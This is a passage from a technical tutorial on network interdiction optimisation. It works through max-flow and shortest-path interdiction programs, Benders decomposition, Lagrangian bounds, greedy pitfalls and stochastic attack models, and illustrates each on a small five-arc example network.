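| $\beta_{ij}$ | The arc crosses the cut forwards and survives, so its capacity counts |

The arc constraint has an effect only if $i$ is on the source's side and $j$ on the sink's side. It then requires $\beta_{ij}+y_{ij}\ge 1$, so the interdictor must either spend $r_{ij}$ to remove the arc or let its capacity $u_{ij}$ count toward the total.

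The program has one variable per node, two per arc, and one constraint per arc plus one for the budget. For the largest test network in Cormican's thesis, a grid of 3,200 nodes and 6,280 arcs, it has fewer than 16,000 variables. Only the $y_{ij}$ have to be declared as integers, since for any fixed attack the remaining problem is a linear program with a 0–1 solution. The problem is still NP-hard, so the program can take a long time to solve despite its small size.

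### Solving the example

For the five-arc network the program is

$$\min\;7\beta_{sa}+4\beta_{sb}+3\beta_{ab}+5\beta_{at}+5\beta_{bt}$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
-\alpha_a+\beta_{sa}+y_{sa}&\ge 0, & \alpha_a-1+\beta_{at}+y_{at}&\ge 0,\\
-\alpha_b+\beta_{sb}+y_{sb}&\ge 0, & \alpha_b-1+\beta_{bt}+y_{bt}&\ge 0,\\
\alpha_a-\alpha_b+\beta_{ab}+y_{ab}&\ge 0, & y_{sa}+y_{sb}+y_{ab}+y_{at}+y_{bt}&\le 1.
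\end{aligned}$$

The best solution has $\alpha_a=\alpha_b=1$, $y_{sa}=1$ and $\beta_{sb}=1$, with everything else zero. The interdictor removes s→a and the cut separates s from all the other nodes, so the only capacity left across the cut is the 4 units on s→b.

Royset and Wood point out that the program amounts to choosing a cut and then removing arcs from it to reduce its capacity as much as the budget allows. The example has only four cuts, so they are all easy to check.

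| Nodes on the source's side | Arcs that cross forwards | Capacity | Best arc to remove | Capacity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | s→a (7), s→b (4) | 11 | s→a | 4 |
| s and a | s→b (4), a→b (3), a→t (5) | 12 | a→t | 7 |
| s and b | s→a (7), b→t (5) | 12 | s→a | 5 |
| s, a and b | a→t (5), b→t (5) | 10 | a→t or b→t | 5 |

The only minimum cut in the undamaged network consists of a→t and b→t, but the best attack targets neither arc. The cut formed by the arcs leaving s has slightly more capacity before the attack, but more of that capacity is in a single arc.

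If attacks have different costs, choosing the best arcs within a cut is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable items that fit a limited budget. These problems are usually small, but the number of cuts makes the overall problem difficult. That number doubles with every extra node, so a network with 50 intermediate nodes has about $10^{15}$ cuts.

### Lengthening the shortest path

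In the shortest-path version, where an attack adds a delay $d_{ij}$ to an arc's travel time $c_{ij}$, the interdictor maximises what the user minimises. The dual of the user's problem therefore has to be a maximisation. It gives each node a number $\pi_i$, with $\pi_s=0$, and the combined program is

$$\max_{\pi,y}\;\pi_t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi_j-\pi_i\le c_{ij}+d_{ij}y_{ij}\ \text{ for every arc},\qquad \sum r_{ij}y_{ij}\le R,\qquad y_{ij}\in\{0,1\}.$$

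The constraints prevent $\pi_j$ from exceeding the travel time to $j$ along any route. The largest possible $\pi_t$ is therefore the shortest travel time to the sink. The program contains no product of variables because the attack changes an arc's travel time and leaves its capacity alone. In *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, Israeli and Wood (2002) formulate the problem as a mixed-integer program, which has both whole-number and continuous variables, and then develop faster methods for solving it.

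Suppose the five numbers in the example are travel times in hours instead of capacities. The route through b takes 9 hours, the route through a takes 12, and the route through both takes 15. An attack that adds 4 hours to s→b lengthens the route through b to 13 hours, so the user switches to the route through a, and the journey takes only 3 hours longer than before. The program gives $\pi_a=7$, $\pi_b=8$ and $\pi_t=12$. Attacking b→t adds the same delay to the journey, and attacking any other arc adds none.

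In 1977, Fulkerson and Harding studied a version in which the interdictor can divide its budget continuously among the arcs. As Yeh explains, their method uses maximum-flow calculations, and the best plan makes several paths tie for shortest. If the interdictor in the example can divide its 4 hours of delay this way, it should first put 3 hours on s→b, which makes both short routes take 12 hours. It then has to delay both routes at once, so it splits the last hour equally between s→a and s→b, and the user's journey takes 12.5 hours.

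A modeller can represent removing an arc completely as a very long delay, but only if the interdictor's budget is too small to cut the user off entirely. Otherwise the answer may depend on the arbitrary delay the modeller chose. *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* (2026) gives a test for a related model in which users travel between several pairs of nodes. It uses the removal costs as capacities and computes a minimum cut for each pair. If every minimum cut costs more than the budget, no attack can disconnect any pair. In the example, where each arc costs 1 to remove, the minimum cut costs 2, so the long delay is safe to use with a budget of one removal but not two.

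### Fitting the program to the application

The variations below change a few variables or constraints of Wood's program and leave the derivation intact.

If attacks can be partial, spending half of $r_{ij}$ removes half the arc's capacity. The variable $y_{ij}$ can then take any value from 0 to 1, and an arc that crosses the cut contributes $u_{ij}(1-y_{ij})$. The node labels $\alpha_i$ must then be explicitly restricted to 0 or 1, because the program can understate the surviving flow if they are fractional too.

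In the earlier drug example, police with 2 million dollars could block only the Nicaragua route, and 20 kg a month still arrived. If they can partly block a route, they can use the remaining million to stop a third of the Jamaica route's 20 kg, so about 13.3 kg a month arrives. Within any cut, the police should spend first where each dollar removes the most capacity, so they leave at most one arc partly blocked.

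Sometimes an attack reduces an arc's capacity by a fixed amount $d_{ij}$ without closing it. The modeller can then replace the arc with two parallel arcs, one of capacity $d_{ij}$ that the interdictor can remove and one of capacity $u_{ij}-d_{ij}$ that it can't. Other attacks don't fit this pattern, such as those in *Exact algorithms for solving a Euclidean maximum flow network interdiction problem*, where the interdictor can strike anywhere on the map and the loss of capacity on each arc depends on its distance from the strike.

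For a two-way road, the program needs an arc constraint in each direction, with the same $y_{ij}$ in both:

$$\alpha_i-\alpha_j+\beta_{ij}+y_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \alpha_j-\alpha_i+\beta_{ij}+y_{ij}\ge 0.$$

The second constraint is wrong for a one-way arc because it counts capacity that crosses the cut backwards. In the example, the cut with s and b on the source's side would have a capacity of 15 instead of 12. *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics* (Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti, 2026) includes both constraints for every link even though it describes its trafficking networks as directed, so its program can overstate the flow that survives an attack.

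If the interdictor attacks junctions instead of roads, modellers usually use node splitting, described earlier, which replaces a junction with two nodes joined by an arc. To make b attackable in the example, the modeller ends s→b and a→b at a node b′, starts b→t at a node b″, and adds an arc from b′ to b″. This arc gets a large capacity if the junction has no limit. Removing b leaves a flow of 5 and removing a leaves 4, so a is the better target.

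Node splitting adds an extra node and arc for each node the interdictor can attack, and Cormican warns that this may slow the computation considerably in a large network. Gupta and colleagues avoid splitting by giving each node its own removal variable. A link then stops counting towards the cut if the interdictor has removed the node at either end.

If goods from any source can go to any sink, the modeller can include several sources or sinks by setting $\alpha_i=0$ for every source and $\alpha_i=1$ for every sink. This is equivalent to adding one source that feeds all the other sources and one sink that collects from all the other sinks, through arcs that nobody can attack. The method isn't valid if each source has to supply a particular sink, because the goods are then separate flows that share capacity, and a single cut no longer determines how much the user can deliver.

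If attacks use several resources, such as aircraft and ground teams, each resource gets its own budget constraint. A military planner may also not know the budget in advance, so Royset and Wood look for all the best trade-offs between the cost of an attack and the flow that survives it. In the example, if each arc costs 1 to remove, the surviving flow is 10 with no arcs removed, 4 with one and 0 with two.

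A planner with a target for the flow can instead minimise the cost of the attack subject to a limit on $\sum u_{ij}\beta_{ij}$. Optimisation researchers call this the flow-blocker problem. Bentoumi, Furini and colleagues show how to obtain solutions to either problem from solutions to the other.

### Common errors

Two quick checks catch most mistakes in the formulation. With a budget of zero, the program should return the maximum flow of the undamaged network, which is 10 in the example. With a positive budget, the analyst can delete the arcs selected in the solution and run an ordinary maximum-flow calculation on the rest, which should give the program's optimal objective value.

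These checks don't detect a poor plan found by a shortcut, such as attacking the minimum cut. In the example, that shortcut removes a→t or b→t and leaves a flow of 5. Nothing in the damaged network looks wrong, since its minimum cut still separates t from the other nodes. The analyst can find the error only by checking the other cuts, or attacks on arcs outside the minimum cut. When the budget allows just one removal, the analyst can try every arc.

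Another common shortcut is to choose arcs greedily, one at a time, as Durbin's program did. Suppose goods travel from a source to a depot over three parallel arcs with capacities 6, 2 and 2, and then to the sink over two arcs with capacity 5 each. The flow is 10. A greedy interdictor who can remove two arcs first removes the arc of capacity 6, which cuts the flow to 4, and then one of capacity 2, which cuts it to 2. Removing the two arcs of capacity 5 would have cut the flow to zero. Solving the integer program for budgets of one and two shows that the best single arc isn't in the best pair.

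Greedy choice fails here because the value of an attack depends on what else the interdictor removes. In the five-arc network, removing only s→a takes 6 units from the user and removing only s→b takes 3, but removing both takes 10, so the two attacks reinforce each other. The attacks on s→a and a→t overlap, because these arcs lie one after the other on the same route. Removing only a→t takes 5 units, but removing it along with s→a takes 6, the same as removing s→a alone.

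Zhou and colleagues prove a condition under which attacks overlap like this, whatever the capacities. Any two attackable arcs must point the same way along every path that joins them without passing through a source or sink, including paths that run against the direction of some arcs. Each further attack then adds no more damage than it would have added earlier. By a classical result, greedy choice therefore achieves at least 63 percent of the greatest possible damage when all attacks cost the same. If any two attackable arcs on such a path always point in opposite directions, attacks can only reinforce each other, and the greedy method may overlook arcs that are valuable only in combination. The five-arc network contains pairs of both kinds, so neither result applies to it.

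## Solving large problems and proving a plan optimal

Greedy choice has a guarantee only when the attackable arcs lie in certain patterns. On any other network, an analyst who wants the best plan has to solve Wood's integer program. The solver must find a good plan and then prove that no other plan within the attack budget leaves the user less flow. It often finds the best plan early and spends most of its time on the proof.

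### How hard the problem is

Some versions are easy to solve. If the interdictor can make only two or three attacks, the analyst can try every combination, as *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* (2025) points out. If the interdictor wants to stop the flow completely, a single minimum-cut calculation, with removal costs as capacities, finds the cheapest way to do it.

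The difficulty lies between these extremes. In Cormican's largest test network, the interdictor could attack about half of the 6,280 arcs. There are about five billion ways to choose three of those attackable arcs and about $2\times 10^{33}$ ways to choose twelve.

Wood proved in 1993 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Royset and Wood describe it as strongly NP-complete, even if every arc takes one unit of resource to remove. "Strongly" means it stays hard when all the capacities and resource requirements are small whole numbers.

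The problem is easier on planar networks, which can be drawn without any arcs crossing. Wollmer's 1964 method for these networks runs in polynomial time but requires equal removal costs. As Cormican recounts, Phillips dropped that requirement in 1992 by using dynamic programming, which builds up the answer from the best results for smaller budgets. The method is pseudo-polynomial, meaning that its running time grows with the size of the budget, so it is fast only if the costs are small whole numbers.

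Zenklusen (2008), in *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs*, extended them to attacks on junctions. Ordinary node splitting can make arcs cross, so he used a different transformation that keeps the network planar. Joining several sources and sinks to one artificial source and sink can also add crossings. Zenklusen solved one case with several sources and sinks, in which total supply equals total demand and the interdictor wants the smallest budget that leaves some demand unmet.

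An analyst might settle for a plan that is provably close to optimal. For planar networks, *Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives* (2015) cites polynomial-time methods that come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* (Chestnut and Zenklusen, 2015) gave the first approximation algorithm for general networks. The algorithm's plan leaves at most $2(n-1)$ times the smallest possible flow, where $n$ is the number of nodes. On a network of 100 nodes that is a factor of 198, which is too weak to reassure a planner.

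A much better guarantee seems unlikely, because Chestnut and Zenklusen showed that an algorithm whose factor grew more slowly than every fixed power of $n$ would give an equally good one for the densest k-subgraph problem, which asks for the $k$ nodes with the most links among them. An earlier method by Burch and colleagues avoided this difficulty by allowing plans that exceed the budget. *An O(1)-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Tree Interdiction* (2015) reports that the method may exceed it by a factor of two.

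All of these results concern the worst case. A solver may still handle a particular road network in seconds.

### Benders decomposition

Only the choice of attacks makes the problem hard. Once the attacks are fixed, finding the user's best flow is an ordinary maximum-flow problem. Benders decomposition, which Jacques Benders published in 1962, uses this by splitting the problem into a master problem for choosing the attacks and a subproblem for finding the user's best flow. Cormican applied this method to interdiction.

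1. Find a maximum flow in the undamaged network and record it.
2. Solve the master problem: choose the affordable plan $y$ that minimises $z$, where every recorded flow $x^k$ contributes the constraint
$$z\;\ge\;x^k_{ts}-\sum x^k_{ij}\,y_{ij}.$$
The resulting $z$ is a lower bound on the flow that survives the best plan.
3. Solve the subproblem: find the user's maximum flow after the plan $y$. This is an upper bound, because the interdictor can certainly achieve it. Keep the plan if it is the best so far.
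4. If the bounds are equal, or close enough, stop. Otherwise record the new flow and return to step 2.

The constraint in step 2 holds because the user can always repeat an earlier flow and lose only what crosses the removed arcs. This loss is at most $\sum x^k_{ij}y_{ij}$, and rerouting may reduce it. The master problem includes only a few of the user's possible flows, so it can overestimate the damage an attack does. Each round adds a flow, which can only reduce the overestimate, so the lower bound never falls. The subproblem's value can rise or fall between rounds, so the algorithm keeps the lowest value found so far.

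On the five-arc network from the last section, with one removal allowed, the number of rounds depends on the first flow. The user can deliver 10 units in more than one way. Suppose the first calculation happens to send 7 units along s→a and 3 along s→b. The constraint is then

$$z\;\ge\;10-7y_{sa}-3y_{sb}-2y_{ab}-5y_{at}-5y_{bt}.$$

The master problem removes s→a and gives a lower bound of 3. But the user can still deliver 4 units through s→b, so the upper bound is 4, and the algorithm needs a second round. The new flow of 4 units along s→b and b→t adds the constraint

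$$z\;\ge\;4-4y_{sb}-4y_{bt}.$$

Removing s→a now gives $z=4$, removing either arc into t gives 5, and the other choices are worse. Both bounds are 4, which proves that removing s→a is the best plan.

Now suppose the first flow sends 6 units along s→a and 4 along s→b. The first constraint becomes

$$z\;\ge\;10-6y_{sa}-4y_{sb}-y_{ab}-5y_{at}-5y_{bt},$$

and the master problem gives 4 straight away. The subproblem also gives 4, so the algorithm stops after one round.

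### Spreading the flow out

The first run went wrong because the flow of 7 units on s→a overstated the arc's importance. One of those units could have gone through s→b, which had one unit of spare capacity. Cormican wanted an arc to carry a large flow only if the user needs it to, so that the flow on an arc better indicates how much the user would lose without it.

His flow-dispersion heuristic picks a maximum flow with a small sum of squared flows, $\sum x_{ij}^2$. Squaring penalises large flows on single arcs. In the example, the flow with 7 units on s→a has a sum of 112 and the flow with 6 has a sum of 103, so the heuristic picks the second. Any maximum flow gives a valid constraint, so this choice affects the algorithm's speed but not the correctness of its answer.

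Minimising the squares exactly in every round takes too long. Cormican tried three approximations, and the best one on the larger problems replaced each arc with several parallel arcs of equal capacity and rising cost. The user fills the lowest-cost copies first, so flow spreads to other routes before it concentrates on one arc. This makes the network larger and uses more memory.

Cormican tested the method on grid networks with random capacities between 10 and 100, where each attack used one unit of the attacker's resources. The times below are solver times, measured on a 60 MHz personal computer for the two smaller networks and on an IBM workstation for the largest.

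| Network | Budget | Benders alone | Benders with flow dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 3 | 5 rounds, 2.5 s | 2 rounds, 4.1 s |
| 100 nodes, 180 arcs | 6 | 8 rounds, 4.6 s | 16 rounds, 38.6 s |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 3 | 8 rounds, 24 s | 2 rounds, 42 s |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 6 | 16 rounds, 39 s | 3 rounds, 60 s |
| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 9 | unfinished after 40 rounds and 6 hours | 7 rounds, 2 min 27 s |
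| 900 nodes, 1,740 arcs | 12 | no result | 15 rounds, 27 min 32 s |
| 3,200 nodes, 6,280 arcs | 12 | no result | 21 rounds, 36 min 57 s |

The heuristic usually cut the number of rounds, but on easy problems it took more time than it saved. It reduced the total time on the 900-node network with a budget of 9. Without the heuristic, all the extra time there had gone to solving the master problem, which gains a constraint every round and has more possible combinations of attacks as the budget grows.

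For comparison, Cormican gave the 3,200-node problem directly to an integer-programming solver and stopped it after almost two hours of solver time without a satisfactory answer. According to the thesis's abstract, Benders decomposition solved this problem in under a third of the solver time, but that run also used flow dispersion. The decomposition took longer by the clock, at 5 hours 44 minutes against 3 hours 9 minutes for the direct attempt when he stopped it, because his modelling software was slow to set up each round. These figures are now of historical interest, but many quick rounds followed by a few very slow ones are still typical of the method.

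### Ruling out plans on the shortest-path version

Israeli and Wood sped up Benders decomposition for the shortest-path problem by adding constraints they called supervalid inequalities to the master problem. Suppose the best plan so far forces the user to travel for 12 hours. Any better plan must attack at least one arc on every route that normally takes 12 hours or less, because otherwise the user would take that route. Unlike ordinary valid inequalities, which keep every feasible plan, supervalid inequalities may discard even optimal plans if the solver has already found one that is equally good.

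The five-arc network shows how this can save work by proving a plan optimal without further calculation. In the travel-time version from the last section, attacking s→b made the user's journey 12 hours long. Undamaged, the routes through a and b take 12 and 9 hours. To make the journey longer than 12 hours, the interdictor would have to attack both routes. They have no arc in common and the interdictor has only one attack, so no better plan exists.

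### Replacing the budget with a price

Royset and Wood approached the maximum-flow problem differently, looking for the best plan for every possible budget. They also wanted a method that didn't need a commercial solver, because they thought a hastily organised headquarters shouldn't have to worry about software licences.

Lagrangian relaxation removes the limit on the interdictor's resource use and instead adds a penalty of $\lambda$ units of flow for each unit of resource used. For each arc that crosses the chosen cut, the interdictor can remove it, which adds a penalty of $\lambda r_{ij}$, or leave it, which adds its capacity $u_{ij}$. The interdictor chooses the smaller amount, so the arc contributes $\min(u_{ij},\lambda r_{ij})$. The best cut is therefore a minimum cut in a network with these new capacities, and one maximum-flow calculation finds its value, $f(\lambda)$.

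This gives a lower bound for the original problem. A plan that costs at most $R$ and leaves a flow $F$ has a total charge of at most $F+\lambda R$. No plan has a total charge below $f(\lambda)$, so

$$F\;\ge\;f(\lambda)-\lambda R.$$

In the five-arc network, a price of 5 reduces the capacity of s→a from 7 to 5 and leaves the other capacities unchanged. The maximum flow is then 9, so with a budget of one the surviving flow is at least $9-5=4$. The minimum cut consists of s→a and s→b, which has a capacity of 4. Only s→a has an original capacity above the price, so the plan removes only that arc. This spends exactly the budget and leaves 4 units of flow, which matches the bound.

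Raising the price per attack step by step produces optimal plans for many budgets but can miss others. Suppose goods cross one arc of capacity 6 that nobody can attack and then two parallel arcs of capacity 5 each. The maximum remaining flow is 6 with no attacks, 5 with one and 0 with two. At a price below 3 the interdictor makes both attacks, and at a price above 3 it makes none. No price makes it attack just one arc, and the best lower bound for a budget of one attack is 3, while the true value is 5.

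Royset and Wood close such gaps by listing cuts. A cut needs checking only if its lower bound is below the lowest surviving flow found so far. For each such cut, the algorithm solves a small knapsack problem to find the best arcs to remove. In the example there are two cuts to check. The interdictor cannot reduce the capacity of the first, which stays at 6, but can remove one arc from the second, which leaves 5. This proves that 5 is the lowest flow the interdictor can achieve.

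They compared this algorithm with a hybrid that began in the same way but called the commercial solver CPLEX 9.1 to close the gaps, so the test measured the benefit of their cut search rather than of the whole approach. On average, the new algorithm was 40 times faster. It solved the largest grids, 40 nodes by 80, for all budgets in 6 to 28 seconds at a tolerance of 1 percent, while the hybrid took 5 to 38 minutes.

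The advantage was smaller on the highways of Maryland, Virginia and Washington, D.C., a network of 3,672 nodes and about 10,000 arcs. The new algorithm was on average 30 times faster with one set of sources and sinks and 15 times faster with another. In the worst of these cases it took 8.5 seconds, compared with 14.2 for CPLEX. CPLEX computes tighter lower bounds, so it hardly had to search, while the cut search had to examine hundreds of cuts for each budget. The cut search was still faster because it checked each cut so quickly.

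### When the user makes yes-or-no decisions

If the user has to decide which facilities to open or which arcs to repair, the user's problem is no longer a linear program, so duality can't merge the two levels. General solvers for two-level problems tend to be slow, so specialised methods exploit how attacks overlap or reinforce each other.

Tanınmış and Sinnl (2021), in *A branch-and-cut algorithm for submodular interdiction games*, studied games in which the user picks items from a list and the value function is submodular, meaning that each extra item adds less value the more the user already has. In one application, the interdictor first makes some sites unavailable, and the user then opens a limited number of facilities at the remaining sites to cover as many valuable customers as possible.

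Their constraints resemble those of Benders decomposition. Take any set of sites the user might choose, and subtract the value the user could lose at each blocked site. Suppose each of two sites covers 10 customers, and 8 of these customers are the same, so both sites together cover 12. If $w$ is the number of customers covered after the attack, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ equal 1 for blocked sites, a basic constraint charges each site its full value:

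$$w\;\ge\;12-10x_1-10x_2.$$

This is valid but weak. If the interdictor blocks only the second site, the constraint guarantees 2 customers, although the first site still covers 10. The improved version puts the sites in order and charges each one only for what it adds to those before it:

$$w\;\ge\;12-10x_1-2x_2.$$

Blocking the second site now leaves the correct bound of 10. Reversing the order of the sites gives a second constraint, which is exact when the interdictor blocks the first site.

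A branch-and-cut algorithm adds such constraints while searching a single tree of partial plans, whereas Cormican's method solves a new master problem every round. On the facility game, Tanınmış and Sinnl solved all but 4 of 108 test problems to optimality, with gaps of at most 3 percent on those 4. After an hour, a general two-level solver still had gaps of at least 54 percent.

Attacks on a flow network don't always overlap in this way. Analysts can identify the networks that qualify using the arc-direction conditions that Zhou and colleagues published in June 2026. The conditions support the greedy method and also let a solver generate strong constraints. If attacks only reinforce each other, the solver can list all the attackable components, starting with those in the current plan, and record how much damage each adds to the ones before it. In any other plan, each component joins a smaller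 group, where it adds no more than the recorded amount. The total of the recorded amounts for that plan's components is therefore an upper limit on its damage.

They tested this on games in which the user can pay to repair the network after the attack. In one set, an attacker could make five attacks that cut supplies or raised demands in real road networks, and the user then met the demands at the lowest cost. Their method solved the Austin network, with 7,388 nodes, in under 300 seconds, while the general solver MibS reached its one-hour limit on networks of 1,603 nodes. In a second set, on maximum flows, their method solved randomly generated networks of 10,000 arcs in under 250 seconds, while MibS reached the time limit at 5,000 arcs.

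Although the networks were large, only about 1 percent of the components were attackable on the biggest ones, so the attacker had about 16 million possible plans in Austin, far fewer than in Cormican's largest problem. In the maximum-flow tests, all the attackable arcs also lay in a single cut of a network built only from series and parallel connections, which guaranteed that the conditions held. An analyst whose attackable arcs are scattered across a road network can't expect the same speed-up. MibS is a general solver for two-level problems, so the tests don't show how the method compares with other specialised ones.

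### Heuristics and learned solvers

A heuristic looks for a good plan without proving how close it is to optimal. Some heuristics search at random and improve on what they find. Others learn from examples. Zhang, Lu and colleagues, for instance, write interdiction problems as integer programs and train a neural network to predict their solutions. Once trained, such a solver can be very fast, which helps a planner who has to solve many similar problems or needs a plan within minutes.

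An analyst can evaluate a plan from a neural network as reliably as one from an exact solver, by checking that the budget covers the arcs to be removed and computing the user's best response exactly. But neither the neural network's confidence nor its record on other problems shows whether a better plan exists. For that, the analyst needs a lower bound, which Royset and Wood's price method provides with one maximum-flow calculation. Suppose the neural network's plan is to remove b→t from the five-arc network, leaving 5 units. The lower bound is 4, so the plan is at most one unit worse than the best.

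Comparing heuristics only with each other can hide how much worse their plans are than an optimal one. Yeh found this in August 2026 when he returned to a model that he and his colleagues had published in 2025, in which a defender has outposts to supply. In the original study, they solved 36 test problems with a heuristic based on swarms of candidate plans. They compared the results only with those of other heuristics, on the grounds that exact methods fall short on large problems.

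Yeh used duality to turn the main part of the model, the length of the attacker's path, into an integer program and ran a free solver on it. The solver proved optimal values for all 18 of the smaller problems, 17 of them in under ten seconds. The published averages were 3.55 percent below these values; the gap was 1.4 percent on three-row grids and 5.7 percent on five-row grids.

The comparison slightly overstates the heuristic's shortfall, because the published figures subtract supply costs and the exact values don't. Yeh therefore also built complete plans, including supply routes, which were still 3.35 percent better than the published averages on these problems. The plans were better than the best of the heuristic's thirty runs on 13 of the 18 problems and very slightly worse on the other five, all on three-row grids.

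The original justification was partly right. Given 15 minutes for each of the 18 larger problems, the solver proved none of its plans optimal, and the gaps between its bounds ranged from about 1 to 6 percent. Its plans were still better than the published ones on all 18. The integer program also leaves out supply costs, which matter more on large grids, where they reach 5.45 percent of the objective.

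Yeh's repeated runs show why a proof of optimality is useful. He solved one problem to proven optimality three times and got the same value each time, although the solving time varied between 658 and 737 seconds. When he reran a problem whose optimum had not been proven, with the same time limit, the result was 3.7 percent worse. Someone with only the second result could not have known that a better one existed.

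### Accepting a plan

Before accepting a plan, the analyst should remove its arcs from the original network data and solve the user's problem again with separate software. The last section recommended this as a test of the formulation. It is just as useful when the solver stopped early or the plan came from a heuristic, because the recomputed flow is an upper bound however the plan was found. If the user can make repairs, the recalculation has to include them and reach a proven optimum, since a poor response by the user would make the attack look better than it is.

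The next check is the gap between this flow and the solver's lower bound. If a solver stops after the first round of the Benders example, the bounds are 3 and 4. Cormican's stopping rule divides the gap by the lower bound, giving 33 percent, while many commercial solvers divide it by the value of the best plan, giving 25 percent. It is safer to read the two bounds themselves, particularly when the surviving flow is close to zero and a percentage means little.

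The capacity values can sometimes close the gap between the bounds without further searching. If all capacities are whole numbers, so is the maximum flow, and a lower bound of 3.2 proves that at least 4 units of flow remain. Royset and Wood also used the specific capacities in their road networks, where they set each road's capacity to a fifth of its speed limit. The capacities were 6, 9, 10, 11 and 13, so no cut could have a capacity of 4 or 5, and they could raise a lower bound of 4 to 6.

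Finally, the analyst should solve the problem for several budgets. The surviving flow should never rise as the budget grows, since an interdictor with more resources can still use the plan for a smaller budget. If it does rise, the solver stopped too early on the larger budget. The results also show how much another attack would reduce the flow. In the network with one unattackable arc of capacity 6 and two parallel arcs of capacity 5, the best single attack reduces the flow only from 6 to 5, and a second attack stops it completely. An interdictor with one attack therefore has little to gain from choosing a better target and should try to obtain a second attack.

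## Planning when an attack on an arc may fail

The plans so far assume that every attack removes its target, but in practice bombs and patrols sometimes miss. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) gives each attack a probability of success. The interdictor minimises the expected maximum flow, which is the user's best flow averaged over the possible outcomes of the attacks. Cormican's thesis sets out an early version of the method.

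### Who knows what

The interdictor chooses its targets knowing only each attack's probability of success. Each attack then either removes the whole arc or does nothing, at random according to that probability. The user sees which arcs are gone and sends as much as possible through the rest.

Let $I_{ij}=1$ if an attack on the arc from $i$ to $j$ would succeed and $0$ if it would fail, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of success. An outcome $I$ lists these values for every arc. If $F(y,I)$ is the maximum flow that survives plan $y$ in outcome $I$, the interdictor solves

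$$\min_y\;E\bigl[F(y,I)\bigr],$$

where $E$ stands for the average over outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

The game is still zero-sum. In each outcome the user gains exactly the flow that the interdictor loses, so their expected payoffs are also opposite. The interdictor doesn't need to know the user's attitude to risk or how likely the user thinks the attacks are to succeed, because the user maximises flow after seeing which attacks succeeded.

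The interdictor takes a risk, so it may not want to minimize the average flow. If it did, it would consider a certain delivery of 5 units and an even chance of 0 or 10 equally bad. *Successive Quadratic Upper-Bounding for Discrete Mean-Risk Minimization and Network Interdiction* (2017) studies networks with random capacities and instead minimizes the level that the flow exceeds with only a small probability, such as 5 percent. In its example, that level is more than twice the ordinary maximum flow if nobody attacks. An interdictor with 40 percent of the budget needed to stop all flow can reduce it to the ordinary maximum. Under either objective, the user sends the largest possible flow, because that is worst for the interdictor in every outcome.

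### Why a second attack on the same route can be worthwhile

Suppose goods must cross two arcs in series, each with capacity 10. If attacks never failed, attacking one arc would stop everything and a second attack would be wasted. If each attack succeeds half the time, attacking one arc leaves an expected flow of 5. Attacking both leaves 2.5, because the goods get through only when both attacks fail, which happens a quarter of the time.

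Plans that are equally good when attacks always succeed may also differ when attacks can fail. The five-arc network of the last two sections has capacities s→a (7), s→b (4), a→b (3), a→t (5) and b→t (5). Two attacks that are certain to succeed can stop the flow in three ways: by removing both arcs out of s, both arcs into t, or s→a and b→t. If each attack succeeds half the time, the last plan is best. Its four equally likely outcomes leave 0, 4, 5 and 10 units, an average of 4.75. Attacking the arcs into t leaves 5 on average, and attacking the arcs out of s leaves 5.25.

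Trying every plan is easy with five arcs. In the largest problem of this kind in Cormican's thesis, the interdictor could attack any six of 84 arcs. That gives about 406 million plans, each with 64 combinations of success and failure.

### An upper and a lower bound

Cormican and colleagues avoid most of this work by combining the two ways of modelling an attack from the section on the integer program. The capacity model closes the arc:

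$$h(y,I)=\max_x\;x_{ts}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_{ij}\le u_{ij}(1-I_{ij}y_{ij}).$$

The penalty model charges the user for crossing it:

$$g(y,I)=\max_x\;x_{ts}-\sum I_{ij}y_{ij}x_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le x_{ij}\le u_{ij}.$$

Flow conservation applies in both models. As before, the two give the same value once the removed arcs are known. They give different values when the analyst replaces each $I_{ij}$ with its average, $p_{ij}$, and this difference makes them useful.

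With average capacities, the capacity model gives an upper bound on the expected flow. Averaging the user's best flows over all outcomes, arc by arc, gives a flow that obeys conservation and fits within the average capacities. The maximum flow at those capacities is therefore at least as large as the expected flow.

The penalty model gives a lower bound. With average charges, the user has to pick one flow and keep it whatever happens. The real user picks a flow after seeing the outcome and so does at least as well. Together,

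$$g(y,p)\;\le\;E\bigl[F(y,I)\bigr]\;\le\;h(y,p).$$

Both halves are cases of Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with its value at the average. For a fixed plan, $h$ is concave in $I$ (its graph bends downwards), so its value at the average is too high. The function $g$ is the highest of many straight lines, one for each possible flow, which makes it convex (its graph bends upwards), so its value at the average is too low.

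When both arcs in the series example are attacked, the true value is 2.5. Each arc has an average capacity of 5, so the upper bound is 5. In the penalty model, each unit of flow incurs an average penalty of one half on each arc. The two penalties add up to the unit's whole value, so the lower bound is 0.

Now split the outcomes according to whether the attack on the first arc succeeds.

| Attack on the first arc | Probability | Penalty model | Capacity model |
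|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Fails | 1/2 | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted average | | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the first attack fails, the arcs have average capacities of 10 and 5, and each unit of flow incurs only the second arc's charge of one half. Both models then give 5, so one split closes the gap between them without the need to work through all four outcomes.

If the two arcs ran in parallel from s to t, both bounds would equal the true value of 10 from the start. The gap between the bounds comes from interaction between attacks, which occurs when the same goods must cross several attacked arcs.

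### The sequential-approximation algorithm

Cormican calls a group of outcomes a cell. Let $q_k$ be the probability of cell $k$, and let $I^k$ be the average outcome within it. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Start with a single cell that contains every outcome.
2. Find the affordable plan $y$ that minimises $\sum q_k\,g(y,I^k)$. The minimum is a lower bound on the expected flow under every affordable plan, including the best one.
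3. Calculate $\sum q_k\,h(y,I^k)$ for that plan. This is an upper bound on what the plan lets through. Keep the plan if its upper bound is the lowest so far.
4. Stop if the two bounds are close enough.
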